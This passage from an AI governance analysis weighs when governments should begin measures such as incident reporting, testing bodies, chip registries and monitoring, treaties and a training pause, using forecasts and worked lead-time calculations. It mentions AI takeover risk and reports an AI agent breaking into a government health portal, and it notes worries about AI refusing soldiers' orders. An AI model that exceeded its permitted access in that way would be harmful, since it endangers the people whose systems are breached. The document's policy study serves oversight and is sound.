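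In November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan proposed "floor preemption" for the revised FRONTIER Act. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could keep stricter rules. ARI and its allies had asked for something similar in September. This would greatly reduce the risk of everyone being stuck with a weak federal law, but someone would have to decide which rules are stricter. If a state demanded more audits than the federal law but fewer incident reports, companies and regulators could spend years in court over whether the state law was preempted.

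### Objections to building capacity

Giving an agency staff and information may tempt it to regulate too much. Winter and Bullock take this risk seriously, and Bullock says he cannot promise that nobody will abuse new powers. They reply that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that most of their measures confer no power to forbid anything. For example, a team that tests models can embarrass a company but has no power to close it.

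The worked example also suggests that preparing is better than waiting unprepared unless prepared governments very often adopt rules they know to be bad. Preparing would still be slightly better even if a government that was in time to act adopted nine out of ten such rules, but adopting the rule at the start would then be better than either preparing or waiting unprepared.

That calculation assumes that the worst outcome is a bad rule, but a government might also use its powers to entrench itself or punish its opponents. If such an abuse counted as a loss of 1,000 points on the same scale, a 2.5% chance of it would cancel the 25 points that preparation adds to waiting. Political control of agencies makes this risk harder to dismiss. A reader commenting on Bullock's article cites a Supreme Court ruling of June 2026 that ended the Federal Trade Commission's independence from the president.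 Winter and Bullock count White House oversight as a safeguard, but it would offer little protection if the White House were behind the abuse.

Winter and Bullock respond by leaving broad new emergency powers off their list. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government punished the company for its position in a contract negotiation by misusing powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries. They admit that officials might need those powers in a real emergency. They also suggest requiring governments to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Such a rule would require reliable tests of whether a system refuses, and legislators willing to bind their own government.

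Their strategy also favours agencies that can act quickly, which can leave the public with less say. Winter and Bullock reply that an unprepared government might end up running a secret crash programme to build advanced AI, which would be far less democratic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has predicted such a programme.

Concentration of power is a bigger problem for MIRI's proposal, because tracking chips and researchers requires much stronger powers than testing models. MIRI's researchers answer that without an agreement, one to ten people might control superintelligence. They would limit abuse through joint international control, narrow legal authority and transparency. This comparison with having no agreement is fair if superintelligence is close, but otherwise states would have taken on surveillance powers for little benefit.

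Preparation can also become an excuse for never deciding. A company that dislikes regulation can praise testing and transparency indefinitely, and a politician can fund another study. In the example, suppose preparation lets the government act in time in 90% of cases, but the government then adopts good rules in only 55% of those cases. The overall chance of getting good rules in time falls to just under 50%, and adopting the uncertain rule at the start would have been better.

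Winter and Bullock accept that a substantive response, beyond preparation, could become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing, but they don't say precisely how to recognise that moment. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a clear trigger for when an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Most of the data needed to check this belongs to the AI companies, which could dispute the result.

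A fixed date would be cruder but harder to dispute. The law that creates a testing body could require the body to decide each year whether to propose binding rules, and to publish its decision and reasons. The law could also require the legislature to vote on any proposal within a set time.

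## Which measures should begin now, and which can wait?

A government deciding when to start a measure would ideally know when it will need the measure. The closest substitute is a forecast of when AI will become far more capable, but these forecasts differ by more than twenty years.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The latest dates come from experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord's view, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, falls in between.

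| Forecast | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific progress | Median 2038; 80% range from 3 to 100 years away |
| Experts, April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional at nearly all desk work, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050; 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
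| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047 |

Part of the gap comes from differences in the questions. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of its panel would agree that such AI exists, which could be well after it is first built. Its dates also assume that this happens before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%, so the experts' overall probability of it happening by 2050 is nearer 40%. The survey also closed in May 2026, before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, then a famous open question about the mathematics of fluid flow, and before METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at twice its historical rate.

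Most recent forecasts have expected AI progress later than it came. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that the forecasters who had been too optimistic were mainly heads of AI companies, who had overestimated it only slightly. A Forecasting Research Institute survey panel predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would manage software tasks of three to four hours with 80% success, but a model passed three hours while the survey was still open. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), published on Planned Obsolescence, made a similar forecast in January that looked too cautious by early March.

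Forecasts have also overestimated the pace of AI progress. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving only 70–90% as fast as in their group's scenario, *AI 2027*.

The same group's dates also move a lot. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single quarter, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, even their most aggressive model assigned less than a 4% chance to the AI-driven speed-up that they inferred from METR's report in November. The November forecast may be right, but a plan built around any one of these dates would have needed rewriting within months. Ord recommends planning for the whole range. He warns officials against picking the date they like, and against waiting for the uncertainty to clear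 up, which probably won't happen until the AI has arrived.

### Planning for early and late arrival

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, argues that early arrival of AI doesn't always deserve the most planning, even though the world would be least prepared for it. A scenario's priority depends on its probability multiplied by its "leverage", meaning how much good a given effort would do if that scenario came true. If AI arrives early, few people will have worked on the problem and the risk of an AI takeover is probably higher. A later arrival would allow time for more people to work on the problem, and for their funding and understanding to grow. The final acceleration would probably also be slower, giving institutions more warning.

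The note compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 one. Forethought thinks researchers and policymakers who can start work immediately may well achieve that larger reduction in the 2027 scenario. Funders probably do more good by planning for 2035, because money is hard to spend well quickly.

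These values are little better than guesses, but slow institutions can apply the basic idea without them. A treaty that takes five years does nothing about a danger that arrives in 2027, however likely that danger is, so it only helps if AI arrives later. A government that becomes more convinced that AI will arrive early therefore has less reason to start the treaty and more reason to choose faster measures.

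Ord makes a similar calculation about writing a book, which takes around five years to have much effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He thinks people who work on AI risk probably neglect projects that take this long.

### How much warning did past advances give?

In mathematics the signs appeared early, but few experts believed them. Around the end of 2024, AI's best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems with known answers, jumped from 2% to 24%. That December, according to Todd, a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem like those that carry a million-dollar Millennium Prize. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), experts still gave only a 10% chance that AI would solve one,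 or help substantially, by 2027. Some were allowing for the prize's two-year wait, but others thought that success on problems with known answers showed little about original work. Todd reports that AI solved Navier–Stokes, one of the prize problems, in September 2026, about 12 months after the *Wave 2* survey closed.

Governments had less time to prepare for AI hacking. In 2025 OpenAI raised its rating of its models' hacking risk from low to medium, and governments did little in response. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of its alarming hacking ability. An OpenAI agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal 73 days later. If governments would not have acted on any sign before Anthropic's announcement, they had about ten weeks to prepare. Anthropic had been using the model internally since 24 February, so requiring companies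 to report such models when internal use begins could have given governments another six weeks.

Forecasters seem to be worst at predicting the things that would make good warning signs. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews the predictions of 421 people, most of whom expected rapid progress. They were close on general benchmarks but underestimated how quickly danger would grow. They predicted a score of 62% on a hacking test, but the actual score was 82%. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological and similar risks to "high", which it did. Public concern grew more slowly than they expected. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did.

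Officials start talking quickly. Members of a congressional subcommittee met to discuss AI nine days after the Mythos announcement, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Rep. Min's office, 2026). Their worries ranged from federal workers' use of chatbots to AI systems that might refuse to let soldiers use lethal force. In September, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, Semafor reported that Senator Ted Cruz was working with two colleagues, one from each party, on a bill about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI by early December.

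Some governments acted much faster than others after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. China had binding measures in force within nine months, and Britain's testing institute published its first results after 18 months. The EU could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, three years and eight months after the release. But ChatGPT was a popular product rather than a disaster, so governments had less reason to hurry than they might next time. Interest in regulation also faded. CSIS recalls that OpenAI openly supported licensing for powerful models in 2023, and that the US government later began opposing state rules on them.

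### A worked example of start dates

An invented example shows how an uncertain date affects the choice. Suppose the chance that governments already need a measure is 0% in January 2027, 20% in January 2029, 50% in January 2031 and 75% in January 2036, and that it rises evenly between those dates. A measure with lead time L, begun at time s, is ready in time with probability

1 − F(s + L)

where F is the chance that the need has arrived by then.

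| Measure | Begun January 2027 | Begun January 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes four years | 50% | 40% |
| Takes one year | 90% | 65% |

A two-year delay lowers the chance that the one-year measure is ready in time by 25 percentage points, but lowers it by only 10 for the four-year measure. The delay moves the one-year measure's completion from 2028 to 2030, when the chance of need is rising fast, and the four-year measure's from 2031 to 2033, when it is rising more slowly. A short lead time alone is therefore not a reason to delay a measure.

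If governments can count on a clear sign 18 months before they need the measures, they can wait for the sign to begin the one-year measure and still finish six months early. The four-year measure, started at the same time, would be 30 months late.

The one-year measure can wait only if governments notice the sign and believe it. Suppose they miss or dismiss it one time in three, and then act too late. Waiting for the sign now succeeds in only

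90% × 2/3 = 60%

of cases, which is worse than ignoring signs altogether and starting in January 2029. A better rule is to start at the sign or in January 2029, whichever comes first. The date alone is enough in 65% of cases, and the sign rescues two thirds of another 25%, so the measure is in time in about 82%.

Part of the four-year measure can also wait. Suppose the first 30 months are preparation and the last 18 are the expensive commitment. A government that starts preparing in January 2027, then waits for a reliable sign of need before committing, has a 50% chance of being in time. That is the same chance it would have if it had committed to everything at once, and it avoids the expensive part if the need never comes.

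### Start dates for the main measures

The table applies this reasoning to the measures with lead-time estimates in the earlier sections. "Hold" means governments should prepare now and make the main commitment only when the sign appears.

| Start | Measure | Lead time | Compressible part | Preparatory step now | Commitment that can wait | Sign that should trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
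| Now | Incident reporting law | 1–2 years | Passing the law | Define a reportable incident; name a contact at each developer | Heavy penalties | Developers report late or not at all |
| Now | Public testing body | 1 year to first results, several to full skill | Hiring and security clearance | Hire staff and test every major model | Power to block a release | Tests find a danger that safeguards don't contain |
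| Now | Chip registry | About 1 year | Political approval | Record serial numbers and owners | Random recalls of chips | Inspectors find chips missing |
| Hold | Monitoring devices for existing chips | 1–3 years, probably more between rivals | Research | Build prototypes and pay experts to break them | Mass production and installation | Rival states open talks on limits |
| Hold | Monitoring built into new chips | 2–8 years | Design, but little of the time to replace old chips | Agree on basic security functions | Rules on what chips report or refuse | States agree on what to limit |
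| Hold | Treaty on reporting AI accidents | 6 months to bind, 3 years to work | Gaps between meetings | Draft a text and set up contact points | The binding duty | An accident crosses a border |
| Hold | Treaty limiting frontier AI | 5 years or more | Bargaining, in a crisis | Draft a text in modules; hold informal talks | The limits | The US and China recognise the same danger |
| Hold | Emergency power to halt a model | 1–2 years to pass, days to use | Passing the law | Pass it with strict conditions and rehearse | Using it | Officials find an imminent catastrophic risk |
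| Hold | Temporary pause in frontier training | Little setup | None needed | Pilot checks on how companies use their chips | The pause | AI can replace a company's software engineers |
| Defer | Technical standards for safety tests | About 3 years | Drafting and votes | Have several laboratories run the same tests | The published standard | Laboratories get similar results |
| Defer | Numerical risk limits | 6 months to 4 years, by agency rule | Consultation and review | Let an agency set and change them | The numbers | Independent assessors reach similar estimates |

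The lead times for monitoring are technical estimates that leave out the time needed to win a rival's consent. For several of the signs, someone must also declare that they have appeared, and companies or governments may dispute that.

Reporting and testing come first because most of the other signs depend on them. Even defining an incident can take years. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the United States passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022 and four years later had not settled what counts as reportable. The EU already requires developers to report serious incidents with the most powerful models, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that the scope of this duty is also legally uncertain.

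Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also recommends that companies publish how far they have automated their own research. This would take little effort, and it addresses the kind of progress Lifland and colleagues expect to matter most.

Companies may not resist the testing body much, since OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls for public institutions that can evaluate frontier AI. But the body needs staff before it is given duties. Under the testing requirement that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed, a developer could release its model if the US centre had not finished testing it by a deadline, so an understaffed centre would in effect approve models it had not finished testing.

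### Preparing for a pause

The Hold rows resemble Winter and Bullock's strategy of building capacity before rules, but they also include measures that Winter and Bullock would not expect to need soon. In summer 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a government could do and how much preparation each option needs.

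A temporary pause needs the least preparation. The government could order companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, which would leave none for training. A longer-lasting rule might require 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that companies publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Enforcing this split would require auditors inside the companies. Another rule could let companies use AI in their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier, so auditors would also have to recognise what counts as AI research. The preferred option, a cap on each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, takes the longest to prepare.

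One proposal is for the government to start with a pilot that reserves 5–20% of computing power for safety research, and to vet auditors before anyone needs them. Without such preparation, an international pause might force countries to switch off most of their AI chips for a while, because nobody could check what the chips were doing. Preparation would make a pause quicker to arrange and less costly.

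A domestic pause could also give slower measures more time. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, which would extend an 18-month warning to 30 months. For the invented treaty in the first section, states needed 18 months in a crisis if they had finished the monitoring research and 42 if they had not. With a year's pause, they would finish the treaty 12 months early if they had done the research and 12 months late if they had not. If China caught up in six months, as MIRI's researchers expect, states that had done the research would still finish in time.

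The trigger for the pause is the weakest part of the plan. Lifland and colleagues are confident that governments should slow AI down once companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. But they admit that by the time everyone agrees this has happened, AI may have passed more dangerous milestones. This suggests adding a fixed date on which the government must decide whether to slow AI down, even if people still disagree about whether the trigger has been met.

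### Why detailed limits should wait

Some of the work behind a technical limit can begin before the limit is set. Laboratories can compare tests now, and a legislature can give an agency the power to set limits later. The number itself should wait, because a wrong one could stop harmless work or allow something dangerous.

The proposed cap on existential risk shows why. As an illustration, Lifland and colleagues suggest an average of roughly 1% per company per month. With three companies, the total risk after 17 months would be

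1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 40%

They describe this risk as enormously high and justify it only by comparing it with a 75% risk if nobody slows down. Assessors whose estimates differed by a factor of two would disagree about whether a company was breaking the law, and METR's existing risk report gives no numerical estimate. Companies would also have a strong incentive to lobby the assessors. A cap on computing power is cruder but much easier to check, so it makes a better first rule.

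### When the forecast or the warning changes

If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, several measures would move to "Now". The middle of their range is a 50% chance before 2028. If that is the chance that the need arrives by then, a one-year measure begun in January 2027 would have only a 50% chance of being ready in time, so nothing that takes a year could safely stay on hold. The AI accident treaty and the emergency power would therefore move. So would the pause, because the Medicare breach happened in June 2026, 18 months before December 2027, and on this forecast the warning may already have come. Work on new chips would lose much of its value, although it would still help if the forecast is wrong.

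Slow measures are more likely to be ready in time under Ord's forecast. If a four-year measure is needed when transformative AI, as he defines it, arrives, starting in January 2027 gives it about an 80% chance of being ready. Starting two years later lowers this to about 71%, assuming that the probability of arrival rises evenly from the 20% he gives for the first five years to 50% by 2038, his median. Under this forecast, governments could reasonably wait for better tests before writing standards, and spend more on training people and building monitoring into chips. They would still begin the cheap measures now, because Ord also gives a 10% chance of arrival within three years.

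The length of the warning matters just as much. If the sign reliably came three years ahead, governments could wait for it before starting even the prototypes of monitoring devices, provided the published estimate of one to three years for this work is right. They would have no margin for delays, however. If the sign came ten weeks ahead, as with hacking in 2026, they could use only emergency powers already in law and testing bodies whose staff were already at work.
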